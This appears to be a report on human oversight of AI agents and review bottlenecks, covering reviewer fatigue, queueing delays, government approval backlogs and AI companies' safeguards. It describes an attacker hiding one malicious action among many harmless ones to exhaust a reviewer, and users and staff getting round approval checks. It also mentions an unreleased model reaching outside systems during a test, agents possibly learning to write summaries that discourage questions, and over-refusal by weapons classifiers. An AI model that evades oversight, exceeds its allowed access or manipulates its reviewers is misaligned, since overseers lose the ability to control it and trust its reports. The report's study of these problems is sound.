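If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, a filter that escalates more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan put this into a mathematical model in June 2026. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

where l is the load so far, counting the current request, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every danger up to request C. After that, the chance falls by a fixed amount with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer is certain to catch a danger at request 50, has an 80% chance at request 60, and has a 20% chance from request 90 onwards.

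Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. They ranged from installing a software package to running a disguised command that deletes everything. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and an AI model scored the ambiguous ones. A filter escalated actions that scored above a threshold, which Turan varied to find the safest setting.

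| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the filter escalates everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a filter escalates too few of an agent's actions, dangerous ones go through without review. As the filter lowers its threshold, the reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions, but the newly escalated actions are increasingly likely to be safe. Each one also makes the reviewer less likely to catch a danger in later requests. The filter should stop lowering its threshold when the next escalation would cause more misses among the other requests than it would prevent.

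The high miss rates partly reflect a difficult set of actions and a weak filter. When Turan weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm and ignored fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost every action. This shows why designers who assume a tireless reviewer are tempted to escalate everything.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In a second simulation, where the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the filter escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of success. If the filter escalates 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. With around 250, the chance of success reaches about 80% even against this filter, so escalating fewer routine actions delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

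#### What the model assumes

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people. If the assumed curve is steep enough, escalating everything will naturally come out as a mistake. The English experts who read up to 200 mammograms without a measurable fall in detection would have a much flatter curve, and escalating everything could be the safest policy for reviewers like them.

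Turan's model also overstates how well a fresh reviewer performs. In it, a reviewer misses no dangerous commands until reaching capacity, but Anthropic's testers missed most of them even early on. The model also leaves out breaks, which matter for a programmer who answers 20 requests, has lunch and answers 20 more.

Turan also argues that reviewers disagree about what counts as risky, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the three reviewers were AI personas, one each instructed to be cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of that disagreement comes from the instructions, so the score doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan alone assigned the labels used to judge the filter.

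### An example with 500 actions

Turan's curve can still help with a practical choice. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions in a day, the dangerous ones are spread evenly among them, and the reviewer's curve has a capacity of 50, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2.

If the software escalates everything, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first 50 requests. Reliability falls over the next 40, with an average of 59%, and stays at 20% for the remaining 410. The expected share of dangerous actions caught is

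(50 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 410 × 0.2) / 500 = 31%

Now suppose a filter escalates only 60 actions but includes 90% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is fully reliable for the first 50 and nearly so for the last 10, and so catches about 98% of the dangerous actions escalated. That is about 88% of all dangerous actions (90% × 98%), nearly three times as many as before, with about an eighth of the work.

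The result depends heavily on the filter.

| What the software escalates | Dangerous actions that reach the reviewer | Share of those that the reviewer catches | Share of all dangerous actions caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 500 actions | 100% | 31% | 31% |
| 60 actions, good filter | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| 250 actions, overcautious filter | 95% | 42% | 40% |
| 60 actions, weak filter | 50% | 98% | 49% |
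| 60 actions, very weak filter | 30% | 98% | 29% |
| 60 actions, chosen at random | 12% | 98% | 12% |

A filter that escalates 60 actions has to include about 32% of the dangerous ones for the reviewer to catch as many as they would by reviewing everything. That is a low threshold, but a filter can miss it if its designers haven't anticipated the kinds of danger that arise. The overcautious filter sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer than the good one does, yet the reviewer catches fewer than half as many, because 250 requests are too many to review carefully.

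How much a filter helps depends on the reviewer. Someone who never tires or errs would catch every danger by reviewing all 500 actions, so the good filter would only do harm, by hiding 10% of the dangers from them. At the other extreme, suppose the reviewer resembles Anthropic's testers and catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Escalating everything would catch about 6% of dangers, and the good filter would raise this to about 14%. Most dangers would still get through, because a filter can reduce overload but can't correct the judgement of someone who approves dangerous commands from the start.

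### The price of attention

The break-even rule recommends a review when p × L × d is greater than R. It leaves out a cost that Turan's model makes visible: reviewing one case can make the reviewer worse at all the cases that follow. Suppose the reviewer still has n cases to examine, each with a chance q of being dangerous, and an extra review lowers the chance of catching each danger by s. If every miss causes the same loss L, the extra review is worthwhile only when

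p × L × d > R + n × s × q × L

The last term is the price of attention. Dividing both sides by L gives

p × d > R / L + n × s × q

In the earlier form of the rule, a large enough L could justify reviewing almost anything. Here a larger L shrinks only the first term on the right. The attention term stays the same, because a larger L also increases the harm from anything the reviewer overlooks later.

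Suppose a reviewer has just finished 50 requests and has 30 left, 5% of them dangerous. With Turan's slope, an extra review now makes the reviewer 2 percentage points less likely to catch each later danger, so the reviewer would miss 0.03 more dangers on average (30 × 0.02 × 0.05). The reviewer has a 98% chance of catching a danger in the extra request, so reviewing it makes sense only if it has more than about a 3% chance of being dangerous. Reviewing a routine command with a 0.1% chance would lose about 30 times as many detections as it gained. These figures hold whether a miss would delete one document or a hospital's records, as long as the extra request and the later ones carry the same stakes.

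The burden isn't always this large. A reviewer who sees only 20 requests a day has attention to spare, so an extra review adds no burden beyond R. A request with far greater consequences than the rest can also deserve a review despite a low p. An organisation that can hire a second reviewer can accept more reviews.

Most organisations don't record how much of a reviewer's attention approval prompts use, so they can exceed the reviewer's capacity without noticing. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. When requests exceed it, the system would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

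### Whether agents make their overseers worse

A break can restore tired reviewers, but Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents also erodes skills that a break won't bring back. They hold developers and employers responsible, because agents' current design leaves users to oversee them without much help.

The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work industrial automation takes over, the less practice operators get, even though they must still step in when something unusual happens. At first, a programmer who used to write database code will notice a dangerous change to it. After a year of approving an agent's changes, the same programmer may know the code less well and rely on shortcuts such as checking whether the agent's explanation sounds fluent or the tests pass.

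Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training, because developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, an agent trained on those approvals could learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage questions. Its users would then check even less. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

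The evidence cited here that overseeing agents is difficult is stronger than the evidence that it causes lasting harm. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether programmers become worse at catching dangerous commands after months of supervising an agent.

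They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions during a plan that keeps changing. However, Wu and colleagues cite some evidence of adaptation. In records of Claude Code sessions, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more. These users may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving each step. This approach could still fail when the harmful action takes less than a second.

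#### Fewer requests and more demanding ones

Mitchell and colleagues propose making users think before they approve important actions. The software could ask users to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind an approval. It could also group related changes so users can judge them together. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

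Some of these measures add effort to each decision, which is reasonable for one software release a week but impossible for 500 commands a day. They therefore depend on filtering out the routine actions first. But a reviewer who sees only 60 actions gets less practice with ordinary ones and may find it harder to recognise what is unusual. Regular work without AI would help, but it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

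A more radical response is to remove people from routine approval. Wang and colleagues oppose relying on AI models alone. They argue that instructions such as "fix this bug" leave out things that only the user knows, and that an attacker who can deceive an agent may also be able to deceive an AI model that checks it. They also found that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they studied left safety decisions entirely to a model. This finding supports their position somewhat less now that Anthropic has made automated review the default, and the popularity of approval prompts was never evidence that users answer them well.

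The argument about missing information is stronger, but addressing it doesn't require a prompt for every action. A user can set a boundary once, such as letting an agent change files only in one folder, and software can then enforce it without relying on the user's attention.

### A shortage of reviewers in government

Some organisations have too few people to review an agent's actions, however attentive those people are. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports an October 2026 speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture. Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer has the staff or contractors for it, and wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

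Rojas would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, in an agency that manages risk well, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, since whoever does it remains responsible for the consequences.

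A department can accept that responsibility without approving every command. It could let an agent sort incoming documents without review but require an official to approve any change to a farmer's payments. But Rojas's conditions also take skilled work, since someone has to set the agent's privileges and respond when monitoring finds a problem. If budget cuts have removed those people too, ending human approval would leave the department without the safeguards meant to replace it.

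## Backlogs, delay and workarounds

When an organisation still requires human approval but has too few reviewers, cases pile up. Waiting times can look tolerable for months and then rise steeply, because they depend on the gap between how many cases reviewers can handle and how many arrive.

### Why a queue grows so fast near capacity

In the simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The gaps between arrivals and the time each case needs both vary at random. The average time from submission to decision is then

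average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in cases per week. Suppose the reviewer has capacity for 10 cases a week.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

Between the first row and the last, the workload rises by less than a quarter, but the wait becomes 20 times as long because cases tend to arrive in bunches. A reviewer with time to spare clears a bunch in a few days, while one who is nearly always busy still has most of it left when the next bunch arrives. Quiet weeks don't make up for this, since nobody can review an application before it arrives. The queue keeps growing for as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

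The formula shows why a manager who tries to keep every reviewer fully occupied will get long delays. It won't predict a real committee's waiting times exactly, because committees meet on fixed dates, hurry when they are busy and lose applicants who give up.

In a first-come queue, a dangerous case waits behind trivial ones. With 9.5 arrivals a week, dangerous and trivial cases alike take two weeks on average. If one case in 19 were urgent and the reviewer always took urgent cases next, the urgent cases would take about one working day on average and the others 2.1 weeks. But if people marked 90% of cases as urgent, those cases would take almost four days and the rest about 13 weeks.

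Changing the order in which cases are reviewed leaves the overall average delay at two weeks. To shorten it, the review body has to add capacity or take cases out of the queue. Letting 1.5 trivial cases a week skip review would cut the average to half a week.

The best order for reviewing cases depends on what happens while they wait. An AI system that cannot start without approval does no harm while it waits, so a committee might reasonably begin with the harmless projects that would help people most. But a security flaw in software that hospitals already use is dangerous every day it waits.

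### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database is a free public list of such flaws, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers and software companies report flaws, and NIST's contractors add details such as a severity score and the affected products. Other organisations' security software uses these details to identify the machines that need repair.

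NIST generally kept up until February 2024, when its contract for the analysts lapsed. Managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). They did not have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until November. Meanwhile, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped payments that had made up about half of the database's funding. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

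NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month.

NIST added to its work by giving every flaw the same scrutiny. It aimed to analyse them all, and it calculated its own severity score even when the organisation reporting the flaw had supplied one. Officials said that those organisations might be biased, but gave the inspector general no evidence. A second score also may not be more accurate than the first. When the inspector general's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, two people chose identical ratings for only 8 of them, though some of the differences may have been small. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check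 their scores.

The inspector general estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by scoring fewer flaws. That is roughly 5% of the database's 2023 annual funding, so duplicate scoring can't have been the main cause of the backlog. The lapsed contract and lost funding started the backlog, and the policy of analysing everything then made recovery harder as reports increased.

The backlog also delayed the most urgent work. Analysts were supposed to prioritize flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The inspector general checked 226 of these and found that NIST had taken longer than one weekday to process 34% of them. The inspector general chose the one-weekday standard because NIST had not set a deadline.

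In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. Reports had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and the agency could not keep up even though it processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. It now prioritises three groups, which AlgeriaTech lists as flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", such as programs with special privileges. NIST still publishes the others but labels them "lowest priority". Users can email NIST to request an analysis, because the agency accepts that its criteria may leave out some serious flaws.

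NIST also moved nearly all the backlogged flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This shortened the official queue without anyone analysing the flaws, although NIST was open about doing so.

The new rules came just in time, because reports were arriving faster than expected. The inspector general had projected more than 60,000 for 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). That is about 9,500 a month, nearly twice the monthly number the inspector general thought a full team could have processed in 2024. In August, NIST asked the public how to automate more of the work, with replies due by 13 October, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026).

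There are so many reports that NIST may never analyse the flaws it does not prioritise. A hospital that relies on unusual software outside the three groups may have to do the analysis itself or pay a company to do it.

### Cloud services waiting for federal approval

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, including AI tools, for US agencies. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "in crisis" in October 2024. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a decision, and the program planned to complete only 50 that year. Final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two.

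FedRAMP named several causes: a board that approved services had shut down for nearly a year, temporary funding had run out, and few agencies could afford to sponsor a new service through the process. It also said that its final reviews had been "trying to eliminate all risk", an aim that gives reviewers no obvious point at which to stop asking questions.

Starting in December 2024, FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowed its reviews to checking whether agencies had the information they needed to judge a service's risk themselves. By September 2025 it had cleared the backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days. It approved 144 services in that fiscal year, according to FedRAMP's timeline. Its budget had fallen, so extra money can't explain the improvement. Because the staffing change and the narrower reviews began together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

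Services that already had approval faced delays too. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval for a significant change took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP acknowledged that its requirements had in effect forced companies to build separate government versions, which cost more and worked less well than the commercial ones. It has since begun to let companies notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission.

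FedRAMP now offers classes of certification with different levels of assurance. In November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Seven products had the entry-level Class A certification, and nearly 100 had begun the process. Those nearly 100 products were at an early stage, unlike the 90 in the 2024 backlog, which were waiting for authorisation.

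#### A product that agencies used during its review

Faster approval is an improvement only if reviewers still find serious problems. A 2026 ProPublica investigation describes how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. In 2020 reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. They were still dissatisfied with the answers years later. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

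The delay protected nobody, because agencies could use GCC High during the review. An internal report in late 2024 said that reviewers had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High, with a warning to agencies, largely because so much of the government already depended on it that reviewers felt they had little choice. A refusal in 2020 would have affected far fewer users.

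ProPublica also reports that FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees left and its smallest budget in a decade. Former staff and contractors say it has become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the programme now has stronger oversight. The number of approvals doesn't show who is right, since it would rise whether reviewers had dropped pointless questions or important ones. A better test would be to re-examine a sample of the approved services in depth and count the serious weaknesses that the faster reviews missed.

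### A six-month wait for a low-risk prototype

Companies that review their own AI projects have run into similar delays. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes a global financial firm, given the name FinCo, where researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research interviewed 17 leaders. FinCo's staff began using unapproved AI tools in late 2022 to write marketing copy and summarise reports, and executives feared data breaches. The firm then spent almost a year writing a comprehensive AI policy, which was out of date by the time it was ready.

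FinCo sorted projects by risk. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals every month, and a corporate committee considered high-risk ones every quarter. Yet one low-risk AI agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

Monthly meetings alone can't explain that. A proposal that just misses one meeting waits a month for the next, so this one must have waited through several or lost time elsewhere. Van der Meulen and colleagues attribute the delay to queues, which formed because the committees received more proposals than they could review on their fixed schedules. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each had their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. FinCo used risk ratings to decide which committee saw a proposal, but low-rated proposals still had to go through a committee and didn't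 get faster answers.

Another financial firm avoided some of this by placing a risk officer on the team building a data platform. The officer attended its operations meetings from the first day and could raise concerns while changes were still easy to make. The platform later passed a full audit with no findings. This is only one case, and an officer who works so closely with a team may become less willing to say no.

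Van der Meulen and colleagues also report that organisations relying on a few basic principles instead of detailed policies made complex decisions in half the time. Better-run organisations may be both faster and more comfortable with short policies, so the policies may not explain all of the difference.

### How much of the delay comes from caution

FinCo could change its committees, but US agencies face obstacles that no review body controls. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on job listings, AI inventories and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies. It found a risk-averse culture in which even talented technologists may choose conventional approaches unless a senior official supports experiments. It also found causes that have little to do with caution:

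- Fewer than 3% of the government's technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills.
- Budgeting begins a year and a half before the money is available, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.
- Agencies rely heavily on outside contractors, and buying from them involves slow contracting rules.
- An agency that wants to survey the public may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months.

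The last of these can make AI less safe as well as delay it. An agency that wants to ask people whether its chatbot gave them wrong advice may have to wait half a year to send the questions.

Brookings doesn't estimate how many months each cause adds, and the queue formula suggests why dividing the delay by cause might not make sense. Suppose a review body can handle 10 cases a week and receives 8. Then mission creep adds 1.5 trivial cases a week, a budget cut reduces capacity by 1.5 cases a week, or both happen.

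| | Capacity for 10 a week | Capacity for 8.5 a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 arrivals | half a week | 2 weeks |
| 9.5 arrivals | 2 weeks | the queue never stops growing |

Either change alone adds a week and a half, but together they produce a backlog that never clears. A head of the body who blamed the budget and an applicant who blamed the trivial cases would both be right. The organisation can often cut the trivial cases sooner than it can add reviewers, because hiring takes months and needs money.

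Adding reviewers helps less when the delay has another cause. FedRAMP and Microsoft spent years disagreeing about diagrams, and more staff might not have resolved that. An organisation can look for the cause by recording how long each case waits for a reviewer, how long the reviewer works on it and how long the applicant takes to reply. Long waits for a reviewer suggest too few reviewers or too many cases. If applicants take weeks to reply, the questions may be unclear or unnecessary, or the applicants may have something to hide.

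#### Cautious and careless at the same time

Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or a way to appeal. Some of these safeguards may have been in place, since an agency could have tested a system and left the form incomplete. Brookings also counted safeguards that agencies listed as "in process", but a system in use before its safeguards are finished is running without at least some of them.

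So agencies may be slow to adopt AI and still fail to show that their riskiest systems are safe. Both problems could have the same cause. The few people who understand AI well enough to monitor a system that helps decide benefits are probably also asked to assess other offices' new writing assistants, which leaves them less time for the benefits system. Brookings doesn't test this explanation, and some agencies may just have neglected the paperwork. If the explanation is right, reviewing fewer trivial uses would make the dangerous ones safer by giving these people more time to monitor them.

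### How people get around a slow review

To avoid waiting, some applicants use a tool without asking, some describe a project so that it attracts less attention, and some give a standing permission that covers nearly everything.

#### Unapproved tools

FinCo's review process was meant to stop the use of unapproved AI tools, but teams that grew tired of waiting returned to them. Vendors also began selling directly to managers who could make no progress through official channels. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that unapproved use spread more widely than before the firm had any rules. FinCo's board then ordered an urgent redesign of the process.

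Delay probably wasn't the only reason unapproved use grew. AI tools also improved and became better known over the same period, so it might have grown under a faster process too. But FinCo made the official route unusually unattractive. It had built an internal chatbot, FinGPT, for safe experiments. FinGPT blocked outgoing internet traffic, hid personal information and logged conversations, but employees still needed approval from both the legal team and a review committee to use it. Someone who wanted to summarise a report that afternoon could get an answer sooner from a public chatbot with none of those protections.

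Because FedRAMP's queue was so long, many agencies lawfully bypassed it by reviewing cloud products themselves, using FedRAMP's standards. The Justice Department approved GCC High this way in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department, before FedRAMP's reviewers had seen the application.

#### Vague and split applications

Applicants can also go through the official process but disclose very little. "A tool to support case officers" could mean a spelling checker or a system that recommends whose benefits to stop. Applicants will learn to write vague descriptions like this if reviewers approve them but spend three months questioning detailed ones.

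Teams can also avoid close review by splitting a project. Suppose a company closely reviews any AI project that could lose it more than $1 million. A team whose project could lose $3 million might submit it as four projects that could each lose $750,000. None would get the closer review, though the company's total possible loss is the same. Teams may have good engineering reasons to work in stages, so reviewers can't assume that every small application is an attempt to avoid review. They would find many of the connections between projects by asking which other systems will use each project's output.

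The federal inventory shows that a use's label can depend on wording. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted uses from the high-impact label when the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses it described in similar terms. Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Brookings presents these as differences of interpretation, not evasion. But an office that wanted to avoid the safeguards could copy wording that had secured an exemption elsewhere.

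#### Blanket permissions

Users of AI agents can avoid review by changing a setting. Before Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it found that 62% of users had turned off permission requests at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can run programs and delete files. The most extreme cases are the quarter of interactive sessions, mentioned earlier, that start with requests turned off.

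The 62% includes some sensible choices, because a programmer who runs the same harmless test 40 times a day gains nothing by approving it each time. The rules that users write themselves are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. That permission is almost as broad, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

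Some of these users may not have realised how much they had allowed, because a rule for Python looks like permission to use one familiar tool. Others may run their agents on isolated machines, where a mistake would do little damage, but the figures don't cover this.

Anthropic's automated check now ignores the broadest of these rules while it is switched on, so it examines the commands they would have let through. The payroll company Gusto adopted the check because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a blocked action. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, and some of the blocked actions may have been harmless. But when engineers turn off all checks, even their agents' harmful actions are not blocked.

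### Why evasion hides risk

A reviewer can catch only the dangerous uses that people submit. If e is the share of dangerous uses that avoid review and d is again the chance that a review catches a danger, then

share of all dangerous uses caught = d × (1 − e)

Suppose an organisation has 10 dangerous uses of AI. A heavy review catches 90% of those it examines, but it is so slow that staff bypass it for 4 of the 10. A lighter review catches only 70% of those it examines, but staff bypass it for just one.

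| | Heavy review | Lighter review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous uses that avoid review | 4 | 1 |
| Dangerous uses that reviewers see | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous uses caught, on average | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Share caught of those that reviewers see | 90% | 70% |
| Share caught of all dangerous uses | 54% | 63% |

The lighter review catches more dangers, but an audit of the submitted cases would make it look worse. The auditor would find 2.7 misses on average under the lighter review and only 0.6 under the heavy one, because the four uses that avoided the heavy review aren't in the files. A manager who relied on the audit would keep the heavy review, or make it heavier after the next incident, and more people would avoid it.

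The lighter review catches more dangerous uses than the heavy one only if it greatly reduces evasion. In this example, the share of dangerous uses that avoid review has to fall below about 23%. At 30%, the lighter review would catch only 49% of dangerous uses, fewer than the heavy review. People who want to misuse an AI system may avoid any review, however quick, so a faster process mainly brings back people who skipped review out of impatience. Some of them may be doing something dangerous without knowing it, such as pasting a spreadsheet of customers' medical details into a public chatbot.

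Evasion also distorts what a review body knows about its own work. Waiting times fall as people leave the queue, which can look like progress. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest treating growing unapproved use and longer decision times as signs of too much control, and more incidents or gaps in records as signs of too little. But an employee who leaked data through an unapproved tool has a strong reason not to report it, so few recorded incidents could mean either that an organisation's AI uses are safe or that the dangerous ones are hidden.

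An organisation can learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's application, such as network logs, software bills and anonymous surveys. One healthcare organisation in the MIT research routes requests to its language models through software that records every interaction and filters out policy violations, so employees don't have to report what they do with those models. The software can't record what employees type into a chatbot on their own phones, so the approved models also have to be easy enough to use that people choose them.

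## Safety review inside AI companies

AI companies can log what users ask their models and what the models do, so their safety teams don't have to wait for anyone to submit an application. Since nobody could read all the logs, the teams search them for users who want help with a weapon or a break-in, and for models that act against their developers' intentions. The second search is called alignment oversight. Dangerous cases are rare in both searches and often resemble ordinary work.

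### Extra safeguards for a model that may be dangerous

A company sometimes has to decide how to protect a whole model before it knows how dangerous the model is. Anthropic faced this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

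Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Opus 4 before it had settled whether the model needed them. These protections guard against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did so partly to test and refine the protections before it had to rely on them. It could remove them later if it concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

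The break-even rule supports this choice, because an attack could kill thousands of people and Anthropic could not yet show that the chance of one was negligible.

Anthropic trained classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, then used them to check users' messages and the model's answers in real time. The classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing, and the company expected them to block some legitimate requests. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For example, two people had to authorise any access to the weights.

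Anthropic limited these costs by aiming its classifiers narrowly at extended help with making weapons. It did not set out to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

In December 2025, OpenAI similarly began planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

#### The rule since 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, makes published risk reports central, provides for outside review of them, and moves its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. In the August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's own argument supported "very low" but that the company chose the higher rating because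 it had become less certain.

Anthropic still leans towards caution when in doubt. But a company that weighs all the evidence in a report seems to have more room for judgement than one whose rule requires a fixed set of protections whenever a doubt is unresolved. The company could use that room to avoid pointless safeguards, or to explain away a threshold that has become inconvenient.

Reviewers can remain uncertain even with access to extensive non-public data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had such access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

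#### Pausing the work

In August 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

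Anthropic paused training for several weeks, but only in its higher-risk environments. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most training has resumed, but some environments still await manual review. Sorting the environments by risk kept the review queue short enough for the rest of the work to continue.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues for a stricter, industry-wide rule that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Every run would get the same scrutiny, but there are relatively few of them, and each is expensive and potentially very harmful. Weeks of review might add little to the total cost of such a run. Requiring the same documentation for every command would be absurd for a programmer whose agent proposes 500 a day.

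### Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones

Over-refusal affects biologists as well as security engineers. A biologist who studies how a virus evades the immune system may use the same terms as someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous, and a classifier's only input is the conversation. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers might even block a question about sarin's formula, although the company didn't design them to.

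A mistake at Anthropic gives some idea of how rare dangerous requests are. From May 2025 to April 2026, its weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A later scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, leaving 440 from other users.

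If the classifiers had been running and had wrongly blocked one harmless exchange in 1,000, they would have blocked about 133,000, or roughly 300 for each of those 440 transcripts. The two numbers would have been equal if the classifiers had wrongly blocked only one in about 300,000. The comparison is rough because a transcript can contain several exchanges, some of the 440 may have been innocent, the scan may have missed others, and contractors aren't typical users.

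Even 133,000 false alarms could be worth accepting. If each wasted ten minutes, the total would be about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of one person's full-time work, which is very little compared with the harm from an epidemic.

Overcautious safeguards mostly burden a few professions. Someone planning a birthday party will rarely trigger a weapons classifier, while a vaccine laboratory might do so every day. If blocked requests delay a vaccine, the harm includes the illnesses it would have prevented, just as the harm from a delayed heart trial includes the deaths of patients who were waiting for the treatment. A frustrated researcher might also switch to another company's model with weaker safeguards, and then neither company's safety team would see the whole project.

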